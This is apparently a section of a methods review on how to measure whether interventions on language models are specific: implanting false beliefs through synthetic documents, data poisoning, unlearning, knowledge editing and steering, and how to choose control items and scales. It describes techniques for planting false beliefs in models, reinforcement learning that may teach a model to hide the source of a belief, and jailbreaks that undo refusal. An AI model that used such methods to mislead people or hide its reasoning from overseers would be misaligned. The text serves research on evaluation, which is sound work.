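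Swapping also works for milder biases if the researcher can read probabilities. Let v be the model's preference for the true answer in log-odds, and b its pull towards the first option. The log-odds of choosing the true answer are v + b when it comes first and v − b when it comes second, and their average is v. With v = 1 and b = 2, the model chooses the true answer with probability 95% when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. If it always gives its most probable answer, it scores 50% across the two orders, even though it prefers the truth by almost three to one once the bias is removed.

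Swapping the order of the answers cannot detect a model that has learned to reject whatever common advice recommends, because that model picks 450 °F over 350 °F in either order. Adding a third option can detect it if that option is a false answer that the training documents never mentioned, such as 250 °F. The table shows what five idealised models would do.

| Model after the intervention | Accuracy with two options | Wrong in both orders | Three options: true / implanted / other false | Open question |
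|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the true answer | 100% | 0% | 100 / 0 / 0 | True answer |
| Has lost the fact and guesses | 50% | 25% | 33 / 33 / 33 | Assorted answers |
| Holds the implanted answer | 0% | 100% | 0 / 100 / 0 | Implanted answer |
| Knows the fact but takes the first option | 50% | 0% | 33 / 33 / 33 | True answer |
| Rejects the usual answer | 0% | 100% | 0 / 50 / 50 | Assorted false answers |

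The third option could instead be "I don't know", which would let a model express uncertainty. But training on thousands of confident documents may make a model less likely to choose that option, regardless of its knowledge.

### Refusals, vague answers and broken formats

Open questions avoid the problems with answer options, but the researcher must decide how to score answers that fit neither the true nor the false account. Suppose that before an intervention, a model answers 100 open questions with 95 true answers and no implanted ones. Afterwards it gives 30 implanted answers, 20 true ones and 25 other false ones, refuses 15 times, and produces 10 malformed responses. Accuracy has fallen by 75 points. Implanted answers make up 60% of the answers that are clearly true or implanted, but only 30% of all responses. If the control effect is 3 points under each scoring rule, the margin is 72,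 57 or 27 points, depending on the rule.

Slocum and colleagues drop ambiguous responses, but their instructions to the judging model define "ambiguous" differently for different tests. In rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, a response that gives neither the true nor the false baking details is ambiguous. In questions about the fact's implications, a response that doesn't mention the false fact generally counts as belief in the truth. If a model mentions the false 450 °F in 10 of 100 responses and no temperature in the other 90, its score for false belief is 100% under the first rule and 10% under the second. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by dividing by all the questions asked, so every model has the same denominator.

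Refusals matter most in unlearning. A model that refuses every question about ricin scores zero on the subject but may still contain the information needed to make the toxin. Because harmless control questions rarely trigger refusals, subtracting the control effect does not correct for the accuracy lost to refusals.

### Uncertainty or replacement

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested whether repeated misinformation makes a model unsure or gives it a wrong answer. The researchers paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as Marseille as the capital of France. They wrote these pairs out in many styles and question formats, then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on this text. In different runs, the false version made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages.

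The researchers classed each answer as correct, poisoned (matching the falsehood) or ambiguous. If the training only caused uncertainty, ambiguous answers should replace correct ones, but the ambiguous share mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. The poisoned share was 5–9% when a tenth of the passages were false, 27–33% when half were, and above 55% when at least nine-tenths were, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upwards, which does not match the 27–33% in the detailed results for half.

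A steady share of ambiguous answers is good evidence of replacement, but the share would also stay steady if some answers went from correct to ambiguous while an equal number went from ambiguous to poisoned. Ruling this out would require tracking how each item moved between the three classes.

Churina and colleagues also compare probabilities directly, by calculating for each question

ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

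and counting the belief as poisoned when ΔLL is negative. The sign alone cannot separate loss from replacement. Suppose the true answer starts with a probability of 0.60 and the false one with 0.02. If they end at 0.003 and 0.004, the item counts as poisoned, but the model has practically abandoned both answers. If they end at 0.05 and 0.60, the false answer has taken over. ΔLL is −0.3 in the first case and −2.5 in the second, so its size is informative, as are the two probabilities themselves.

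The most heavily poisoned models preferred the false answer strongly enough to suggest that a false belief had replaced the true one. In the final layer, the average log-odds in favour of the true answer were about −7.3 when all the passages were false, so the model typically preferred the false answer by more than a thousand to one. The average was −4.5 when nine-tenths of the passages were false, but only −1.5 when half were. Individual questions varied widely, so the −1.5 average could reflect a mixture of replaced, uncertain and intact beliefs.

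The training also damaged some answers in ways unrelated to the facts. One question was what hockey players hit back and forth. Before training, the model answered "puck" in every format. Afterwards, it answered "ball" in direct and true-or-false questions, but its output was often verbose or malformed when it had to respond in JSON (a structured data format) or with a plain yes or no. A scoring script that accepts only the right word would count those failures as lost knowledge.

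### Testing how deep the new answer goes

A model may also give the new answer only when asked directly. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Nine were egregious, such as honeybees flying at over 80 miles per hour, and five were subtle, such as Roman concrete absorbing methane from the air. Another five concerned events before the end of the model's training data, including a false result for a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, and the last five concerned later events.

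The researchers implanted each fact in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the most effective one. For knowledge editing, they broke a description of the false world into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to each. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 documents per fact.

The tests of generality used practical tasks, questions about implications and rough numerical estimates. Prompting and synthetic documents both affected the answers, although egregious facts carried over less well to practical tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest, and using more rewordings of each claim did not help.

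Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the model was asked direct questions, but much less well on the indirect tests. A researcher who asked only direct questions would therefore measure nearly the same target effect for a shallow change and a deep one.

The number of documents also mattered, with implanted beliefs typically appearing once it reached somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that makes reviewers skip code. Reducing the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the amount of training constant, lowered belief in this claim on open questions from 80% to 50%.

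To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. Beliefs from synthetic documents weakened only slightly, while those from prompts weakened substantially. In Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently reduce belief, and the model switched positions in at most about 10% of its reasoning traces.

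Contrary evidence had more effect. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account, but a search that returned the false account moved the unaltered model by a comparable amount for most types of fact. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models are generally sensitive to authoritative evidence in their context, so abandoning an implanted belief under these conditions does not show that the belief was shallow.

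The internal tests were stricter. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 non-implanted facts. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe missed only the most plausible falsehoods, which were all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events when the researchers left the implanted true facts out of its training. The probe was probably detecting traces of synthetic training as well as falsehood, which makes a probe score hard to use as a target effect.

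The appendices measure side effects by *salience*, meaning how readily the model brings up the implanted subject. After training on synthetic documents alone, one model answered a general question about drugs for rare neurological diseases by citing the drug from its implanted fact. The tag and web pages described earlier made such mentions rarer, though the model still brought up the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Salience doesn't measure whether the model's other knowledge survives, so it cannot provide a control effect. Salience may also inflate the target effect, because a model may mention 450 °F when training has made the number prominent, and the judge may count the mention as belief.

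### A high score from a system prompt

The honey experiment described earlier also included prompts that did not tell the model to pretend. One prompt, which only stated that honey spoils, did poorly on most measures but well on the simplest multiple-choice questions. The experiment repeated a study by Wang and colleagues, in which a false fact in the system prompt scored around 70% on two-option questions, even when it was egregiously false.

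The experimenter then added ten examples in which a model answered in line with blatant falsehoods, such as the Pacific Ocean being smaller than Lake Superior. With these examples, the prompted model outscored the finetuned one on all four measures, including the open questions.

These scores are a serious problem for the specificity margin. The instruction to pretend that honey spoils got perfect scores, and it should not change answers about the boiling point of water. The target effect would be close to 100 points and the control effect close to zero, so the margin would be nearly perfect even though the model's belief about honey had not changed. Control questions cannot detect this, because role-play can affect only the answers that the instruction covers.

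These scores cannot rule out that finetuned models are role-playing, but the result doesn't show that they are. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend also did well on open and two-option questions, but did poorly once told to scrutinise its reasoning. The pretending model in the honey experiment withstood its challenges, so one challenge prompt is not enough to detect role-play.

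Another test is to put the false fact in conflict with a different goal. Slocum and colleagues created situations in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the training cutoff, the pretending model acted on the false fact much less often than the model trained on synthetic documents. The test depends on the model's aversion to harm staying active during role-play, which is not certain.

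### Making a model believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for each false belief. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

The *belief rate* counts a response only if it follows the fact and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. In one test, the original model went along with the supplied falsehood in 30% of responses, but in only 8% without citing its source. On simple questions, the belief rate for new facts rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But when a user challenged these beliefs over several turns, they held up less well than beliefs from ordinary synthetic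 document finetuning.

A model might not mention the source and still represent the fact as false, so the researchers also examined its activations with a *Jacobian lens*. This method uses a fitted linear map to identify the words that middle-layer activations make more likely. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In the newly trained model, a false fact in the tag produced about as few of them as a true one.

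This is evidence against concealed disbelief, but the lens was fitted to the original model, and training may have changed how the activations encode falsity. The trained models also gave a weaker falsity signal than the original for false statements outside the tag, so part of the drop may be unrelated to believing the tagged fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose again and matched that of ordinary synthetic document finetuning on some tests. They warn that the training may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag. Once a researcher has trained a model on a target measure, a high score on that measure is weak evidence of belief and should not be used to calculate a margin.

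### Choosing a target measure

For an implanted belief, the margin is best based on how much the implanted answer's share of all responses rises. The questions should be open-ended, or they should offer a third option that is also false and present the options in both orders. Using the fall in accuracy instead inflates the target effect, because it also counts forgetting, refusals and badly formatted answers. Dropping ambiguous responses from the score or keeping the options in a fixed order can also inflate the effect.

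Unlearning should be measured by the fall in accuracy, with refusals and malformed responses counted separately. Accuracy should fall to about chance but not far below it, unless the method deliberately teaches a wrong answer, as Wang and colleagues did with dangerous knowledge.

Researchers should also give the unaltered model the same test with an instruction to pretend it holds the target belief. If it scores as high as the altered model, the measure cannot distinguish belief from role-play, and a margin based on it shows only that the answers changed selectively. Challenges and indirect tasks are more demanding tests, but researchers must then apply them to the control questions too. Suppose an implanted belief appears in 90% of direct answers and still appears in 60% after a challenge, up from zero in both cases. On the control questions, direct answers don't change, but the share of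 true answers that survive a challenge falls from 95% to 80%. The margin is then 90 points on direct questions and 45 under challenge. Subtracting the direct control effect from the challenged target effect would give 60 and hide that the model now gives up true beliefs more easily.

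## Near and far control items

The control effect depends on which questions serve as controls. An intervention on the belief that cakes bake at 350 °F might disturb what a model knows about bread but not what it knows about geography. Questions about capital cities would then give a larger margin than questions about bread. A *near control* is close to the target in subject matter, and a *far control* is unrelated to it.

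### Controls at different distances

Researchers who edit facts in language models usually write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the cake example, the subject is cake, the relation is the best baking temperature, and the edit replaces the object 350 °F with 450 °F. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for knowledge editing, checks that an edit doesn't change the model's answers about other properties of the subject, the same property of other subjects, or the object itself. The table adds three kinds of control that are more distant from the edited fact.

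| Control | Example | Explanation ruled out if the answers hold |
|---|---|---|
| Another attribute of the same subject | Which ingredient makes a cake rise? (Baking powder) | The intervention disrupted everything the model knows about cakes |
| The same attribute of another subject | How hot should the oven be for meringues? (About 200 °F) | The model now answers 450 °F to any question about ovens |
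| Another fact about the new answer | What is 450 °F in Celsius? (About 232 °C) | The intervention changed what the model knows about the temperature itself |
| Another fact in the same field | Which gas does yeast produce in dough? (Carbon dioxide) | The model lost its knowledge of baking |
| An unrelated fact | What is the capital of Australia? (Canberra) | The model now prefers false answers in general |
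| A general benchmark | MMLU | The model became worse at understanding questions, reasoning or answering in the required format |

These controls are most informative together. A model that answers 450 °F to every question about ovens gets only the meringue question wrong, whereas one that has learned to contradict common knowledge also gets the Canberra question wrong. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) therefore uses separate scores for other attributes of the edited subject and for neighbouring subjects. The "neighbourhood prompts" in CounterFact, a common test set for editing, also cover neighbouring subjects.

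Near controls are harder to write than far ones. A question about meringues is a better near control than one about cupcakes, because a model that believes cakes need 450 °F should also change its answer about cupcakes.

### Why far controls make almost any intervention look specific

If an intervention barely affects the controls, the margin nearly equals the target effect. This tends to happen when the controls are unrelated facts or general benchmarks, even if the intervention has damaged nearby knowledge.

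In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The methods had to make the model forget facts about well-known people, such as Stephen King, but keep closely related facts. Across 15 altered versions of the model, MMLU accuracy stayed between 62.7% and 63.6%, compared with 63.3% for the original. Scores on the related facts fell by 6 to 26 points.

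The next table shows five of these versions. The target and neighbour losses are averages over fill-in-the-blank and ordinary questions, scored by how much of the reference answer the model reproduces. All figures are in points, and a negative loss means the score rose.

| Method | Target loss | Neighbour loss | MMLU loss | Target minus neighbour | Target minus MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.7 | 7.7 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
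| Refusal training | 16.8 | 9.6 | −0.3 | 7.2 | 17.1 |
| NPO | 47.2 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| RULE | 49.6 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 49.6 |
| KARU | 58.7 | 19.8 | −0.2 | 38.9 | 58.9 |

Gradient ascent makes the unwanted answers less probable, and NPO trains the model to disprefer them. RULE and KARU, Xu and colleagues' own method, use reinforcement learning. Gradient ascent damaged the neighbouring facts almost as much as its target, so its margin is only 2 points. When MMLU is the comparison instead, its effect seems modest but specific. RULE did not change the MMLU score but lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 26 points. The last column is not strictly a specificity margin, because MMLU measures accuracy and the other tests measure overlap with a reference answer, but anyone who reports a large target effect beside an unchanged MMLU score is making this comparison.

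A broad benchmark also hides local damage. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, a 20-point loss in one subject lowers the average by only 0.35 points.

Averages over everything a model should keep have the same problem, as Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They trained an image classifier to sort photographs into 20 groups, then used an unlearning method called DELETE to make it forget aquarium fish, one of five kinds in the "fish" group. Accuracy on new photographs fell from 90% to 0.7% for aquarium fish, from 80% to 2.8% for the other four kinds of fish, and from 85.3% to 82.1% for the 95 kinds outside the group. The margin is 86 points if the controls come from outside the group and 12 if they are other fish. The average loss over all 99 kinds that the classifier should have kept is only about 6 points.

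This case is extreme because all five kinds share the label "fish", so a method that stops the classifier from using that label makes it misclassify them all. But Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a text classifier that had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. One method, SalUn, reduced this error from 78% to 12% on new sentences. Accuracy fell by 38 points on non-toxic sentences about the same people and by less than 5 points on other sentences.

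### How damage changes with distance

Sorting controls by subject matter relies on the researcher's judgement of what is close. Xu and colleagues measured distance inside the model instead. Let h be the model's internal representation of a question it should still be able to answer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of its representations of the material to be forgotten. The distance is

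d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the material to be forgotten varies little. Xu and colleagues plotted it against how far the model's answers drifted after unlearning. The answers drifted most on questions closest to the forgotten material. The distances changed by only 1.1% on average during training, so researchers can calculate them before training and choose controls without knowing where the damage will be.

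Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive the effect for a simple linear model, which predicts a number from an input x as wᵀx. To forget an example with input x_f and correct value y_f, gradient ascent increases the squared error on it. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = 2η(wᵀx_f − y_f) x_f

where η is the step size. The prediction for another input x_q therefore moves by

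2η(wᵀx_f − y_f) ⟨x_q, x_f⟩

where ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures the overlap between the two inputs. If they have no overlap, the prediction for x_q does not move at all. Compared with a model that never saw the forgotten example, the expected extra squared error on x_q is proportional to ⟨x_q, x_f⟩², apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Halving the overlap therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

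A language model is far from linear, but its facts also share weights and representations, so a similar mechanism is plausible. Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in image classifiers, where several unlearning methods did most of their damage on pictures that resembled the deleted ones.

All this evidence comes from unlearning. Synthetic document finetuning may behave differently because it can also narrow the gap between true and false statements in general, as the cake training did in smaller models. Near controls are the most sensitive to damage that spreads from the target, but far controls are still needed to detect a general change.

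### A retrained model as the reference

The control effect is measured by comparing the altered model with the original, which is appropriate only if the original's answers are the right standard for every control. This assumption is weaker for controls close to the target. For example, if a developer has to delete half of the couch photographs from a training set, a model retrained from scratch without them will probably be worse at recognising couches, so some loss on other couch photographs is a proper result of the deletion.

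Dolgova and Stich therefore use a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data as their reference. For any group of examples,

damage = accuracy of the retrained model − accuracy of the unlearned model

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by deleting half of the training pictures of couches. A model retrained without those pictures recognised 72.1% of all new pictures and 49.6% of new couches. A method called influence unlearning seemed to do almost no damage, with 71.5% accuracy overall, but the resulting model recognised only 32.0% of new couches. Its accuracy on the couch pictures that remained in the training set was 74.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. On the usual summary measures, influence unlearning ranked second of seven methods, behind the one that Dolgova and Stich propose.

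An equivalent reference for the cake belief would be a model trained from scratch on a corpus in which every recipe gives 450 °F. Training a large language model this way usually costs too much. Xu and colleagues had no retrained model either, so they used invented facts to estimate how a model behaves when it has never learned something. The original model's predictions for the key words were much less certain on 50 invented facts than on 50 real ones (average entropy 3.96 versus 1.42). The invented facts provide a standard for the targeted items, but not for the near controls.

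Near controls should be facts that the unlearning method did not train on. Otherwise, the test may measure only how well the method protected a particular list. Many unlearning methods include extra training on the data the model should keep. In the linear setting of Dolgova and Stich's theory, enough of this training restores agreement with the retrained model on those examples, but not on new ones that overlap with the deleted data. KARU similarly gives extra training to the retained questions closest to its target, and adding this step raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 in one version.

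### Comparing methods at an equal target effect

In the table of unlearning methods, gradient ascent has the smallest neighbour loss, and KARU's is more than twice as large. Gradient ascent also removed very little of the target, so its neighbour loss may only be small because it was applied weakly. Comparing margins doesn't solve this problem, because a margin can grow with the target effect even when selectivity stays the same. For example, a method that damages near controls by one point for every four points of target effect has a margin of 15 when the target effect is 20 and a margin of 45 when it is 60.

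A fairer comparison is to run each method at several strengths, plot the control loss against the target effect, and compare the control losses where the target effects are equal. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) do this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* to test whether unlearning does more damage when a model's representations of the target and of other knowledge are *entangled*, meaning that they share structure. They varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method fixed, whereas earlier studies had varied the data or the method.

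The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. To separate biology from other subjects, they reserved a small part of each network for it: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in every layer. During special training steps, biology articles updated only this part, and the researchers switched it off for a tenth of the other articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. These steps made up 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, depending on the model.

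Biology became more separate by all three measures as this share rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The researchers then made each model unlearn biology, and used articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as near controls. None of the unlearning methods trained on these articles.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means that a model gave the actual next word about a third less probability than before, on a geometric average. They measured every change from the model's own starting loss, because the six models were not equally good to begin with. They also stopped unlearning soon after a model became worse at biology than one trained without any biology articles, since any further rise in loss reflects general degradation.

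The results for the near controls differed by method:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** makes biology text less probable while training on other text. The most entangled model lost about four times as much on the near controls as the models with 60% or more of the special training.
- **Weight divergence regularisation** pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on other text. The models came out in the same order, but the differences were small and the standard errors overlapped.
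- **RMU** pushes the model's activations on biology text towards random directions and holds them in place on other text. The models showed no clear order.

RMU also did by far the least damage, and Wybitul and colleagues conclude that the losses were too small for them to determine an order. On the more distant articles, however, RMU showed the effect, with roughly four times as much damage in the most entangled model.

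The experiment is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage near the target, though the special training may have changed other properties of the models too. It also concerns a whole field rather than a single belief. The result suggests that the same question can be a near control in one model and a more distant control in another.

### The same control in a different context

A researcher can also move a control question closer to the target by putting target material in the prompt, without changing the fact the question asks about. *RA²* (2026) tests this with WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. After RMU had removed such knowledge from a model, the model scored 56.4% on MMLU. When a WMDP example preceded each MMLU question, it scored 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model could still give many of the answers when the prompt contained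 only the question, so it had not lost them. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* reports a related failure in editing, where even a single edit can significantly damage answers about other facts when the edited subject appears in the prompt.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, include this kind of failure in their account of specificity for steering. They divide specificity into three parts:

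- **General specificity** means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- **Control specificity** means that behaviour closely related to the target survives.
- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives in unfamiliar or adversarial contexts.

The researchers tested five steering methods on four open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. One use was to reduce overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests. For the robustness test, they put jailbreak prompts in front of the harmful requests.

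In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, none of the five methods significantly changed scores on MMLU or a mathematics test. The model's safety score on plain harmful requests started at 0.97, and the methods' effects ranged from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 0.10. With jailbreaks, the score started at 0.55 and fell by between 0.19 and 0.30. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though the researchers had built the steering vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

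The second use was to make models follow the text in their prompt when it contradicts what they remember. The related behaviour was answering correctly from memory when the prompt contained no text. On the same Llama model, accuracy without any text started at 0.49 and changed by at most 0.06. The robustness test added a distracting passage, such as one about the 1996 college basketball championship before a question about the 1994 one. Accuracy on this test started at 0.46 and fell by between 0.21 and 0.25, so the steered model answered about half as many questions correctly as before. General scores mostly stayed stable again, but one method lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by 27 points.

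Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause of the first failure in the models' activations. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front had activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects jailbroken harmful ones. Tuning the vector on known jailbreaks might help, but they warn that this may not carry over to new attacks.

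For the cake belief, a researcher could ask the yeast question on its own, after a paragraph about cakes, and after one of the false recipes. The researcher should also give the original model the same prompts, because a false recipe may mislead it too.

### One intervention, several margins

*RippleBench* (2025) treats the side effects of an intervention as a curve and not a single number. Its *ripple-effect function* gives the average change in knowledge for concepts at each distance from the target, with distance based on how Wikipedia topics rank in a search. *PreUnlearn* (2026) uses a coarser division into the target, closely related passages and passages from other fields. If C(x) is the control effect at distance x, the margin at that distance is

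M(x) = T − C(x)

Suppose a researcher implants the 450 °F belief and asks 100 two-option questions at each distance. To keep the scale the same, the researcher cuts each MMLU question to the right answer and one wrong answer. The target effect is 80 points. The last column shows how many times larger general damage would have to be on the targeted items than on each set of controls to explain the whole target effect.

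| Control items | Control effect | Margin | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking temperatures of other foods | 32 | 48 | 2.5 |
| Other facts about cakes | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Other facts about baking | 8 | 72 | 10 |
| Unrelated facts | 2 | 78 | 40 |
| MMLU questions | 1 | 79 | 80 |

In this made-up example, the margin for a single intervention ranges from 48 to 79, depending on the control items. The first row shows that the intervention also changed many of the model's answers about how to bake other foods. Someone who reported only MMLU would miss this and conclude that the intervention changed one belief. It is more accurate to say that it changed the model's beliefs about baking temperatures, disturbed some of its knowledge of cakes, and left most other knowledge alone.

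Averaging all the controls together would not help, because the average depends on how many questions the researcher happened to write at each distance. With equal numbers at all five distances, the control effect is 12.6 points and the margin is 67 points. With 10 questions about other baking temperatures, 10 about cakes and 180 unrelated ones, the control effect is 4.4 points and the margin is 76 points.

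The curve also allows comparisons that a single margin cannot support. A second intervention might have the same target effect and a control effect of 8 points at every distance. Its margin would always be 72, which is larger than the first intervention's near the target and smaller far from it. A researcher studying a model's baking advice might prefer the second intervention. One studying how the false belief affects the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks would be better off with the first, because it does less damage there.

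The uncertainty in the difference between two points on the curve comes only from the control items, because both margins use the same target effect and it cancels. With 100 independent questions in each row and no changes from wrong to right, the 6-point difference between other baking facts and unrelated facts has a 95% interval from about 0 to 12 points. Adding questions about the target belief would not narrow this interval.

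## Matching control items on difficulty and confidence

A control question can be close to the target in subject matter even when the model's answer to it is much harder to change. For example, a model might be only fairly sure how hot the oven should be for a cake (the target) but almost certain that yeast produces carbon dioxide (the control). General damage could then change the cake answer and leave the yeast answer almost as it was. Subtracting the control effect would not remove that damage from the target effect.

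### How uniform damage creates a margin

Suppose an untargeted intervention lowers the log-odds of every right answer by 1. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so the intervention divides the odds of each right answer by e, or about 2.72. If the model gives the right answer on a control fact a probability of 98%, the odds are 49 to 1 and fall to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If it gives the right answer on the targeted fact a probability of 70%, the odds are 2.33 to 1 and fall to 0.86 to 1, or about 46%.

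| | Before | After | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted items | 70% | 46.2% | 23.8 | 1 |
| Control items | 98% | 94.7% | 3.3 | 1 |
| Margin | | | 20.5 | 0 |

The margin is about 20 points even though the intervention did not target any particular belief. Recording only the model's most probable answer on two-option questions would raise the margin to 100 points, because the model would now get every targeted item wrong and every control item right.

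The cause is the curve that links log-odds to probability. A small loss of δ units lowers a probability p by about

δ × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.02 at 98%, so a fact known at 70% loses about ten times as many percentage points from the same slight damage as one known at 98%.

This weakens the earlier worked example, in which general damage could explain losses of 38 points on the targeted items and 3 on the controls only if it were nearly 13 times as large on the targeted items. If the controls had started at 99.5% and the targeted items at 70%, uniform damage that lowered the controls by 3 points would have lowered the targeted items by 46.

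### The scale can decide the sign

Log-odds remove the false margin in this example only because the example assumes that damage is uniform in log-odds. In other cases the two scales can disagree about the sign of the margin. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 0.60 to 0.50 on the targeted items and from 0.98 to 0.95 on the controls. The margin is +7 points in probability. In log-odds, the targeted items lose 0.41 and the controls lose 0.95, so the margin is −0.54. The controls lose more in log-odds because their error rate rose by a factor of 2.5, from 2% to 5%, while the error rate on the targeted items rose only from 40% to 50%.

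Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, compare tasks in two open models by dividing the altered model's score above chance by the original model's score above chance. On this scale, if the questions in the last example have two options, the targeted items lose all of their above-chance performance and the controls lose about 6% of theirs, so the margin is +94 points.

Each scale cancels a different kind of general damage:

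- **Probability** cancels damage that costs every item the same number of points.
- **Log-odds** cancel damage that weakens the model's preference for every right answer by the same amount.
- **The share of above-chance performance** cancels damage that makes the model guess on a fixed share of questions.

A margin can be too small when the model knows the control items better than the targeted ones and the intervention makes it guess at random. Suppose the model starts guessing on a tenth of all two-option questions. Its accuracy falls from 98% to 93.2% on the well-known control facts and from 70% to 68% on the less familiar targeted ones. The controls lose 4.8 points and the targeted items lose 2, so the margin in probability is −2.8 points.

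No scale is right for every intervention. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is as large in log-odds as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09, so a trivial change in a few near-certain controls can dominate the control effect. The share of above-chance performance is unstable for items that start near chance. Kean and Boix-Adsera decline to interpret one puzzle task because the unaltered Qwen model scored 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Researchers should report the margin in both probability and log-odds. If the margin's sign differs between the two, they should justify choosing one scale over the other before claiming specificity.

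### Which margins survive a change of scale

Psychologists have dealt with this problem since 1978, when Loftus argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that a response probability is interesting only as evidence about an underlying quantity, such as memory. Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. The specificity margin is an interaction because it measures how much an intervention's effect depends on the kind of item. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction *removable* if rescaling the scores without changing their order could make it disappear.

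They illustrate this with a 100 km car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. The benefit of speeding up therefore depends on the starting speed if it is measured in time, but not if it is measured in speed.

Interactions that cross over are not removable. To see why, let t₀ and t₁ be the targeted score before and after the intervention, c₀ and c₁ the control score, and f any increasing change of scale. The margin on the new scale is

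M = [f(t₀) − f(t₁)] − [f(c₀) − f(c₁)] = [f(t₀) − f(c₀)] + [f(c₁) − f(t₁)]

If the targeted items start above the controls and end below them, both brackets on the right are positive for every f, so the margin is positive on every scale. The same is true if the targeted score falls while the control score rises. In the uniform-damage example, the targeted items started and ended below the controls, so a change of scale could remove the margin.

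This is a good reason to choose controls that the model knows slightly less well than the targeted items. If the targeted items fall from 97% to 57% and the controls from 95% to 92%, the margin is positive on any scale. Equal baselines would work almost as well, since the sign would then depend only on which set ends lower. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because data can rarely establish that two scores are exactly equal.

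The guarantee applies to four single scores. When each score is an average, converting every item to log-odds before averaging can still give a different sign, because a few extreme items may dominate. The guarantee also doesn't establish that general damage was equal on both sets, since two facts with the same baseline may differ in how easily the model loses them.

Few psychologists seem to know about removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions of this two-by-two form in a year's articles in one journal, and classed only four as nonremovable. When they showed a removable interaction to 100 students and faculty members, four recognised the problem. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list right-or-wrong outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases affected. Most scores for language models are one or the other.

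### Specific deficits in schizophrenia research

Research on schizophrenia faced a problem similar to the uniform-damage example. Patients with schizophrenia tend to do worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for *differential deficits*, or especially poor performance on particular tasks. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), Chapman and Chapman recall that contradictory findings led them to suspect that some of these deficits, including ones they had reported, merely reflected the general deficit.

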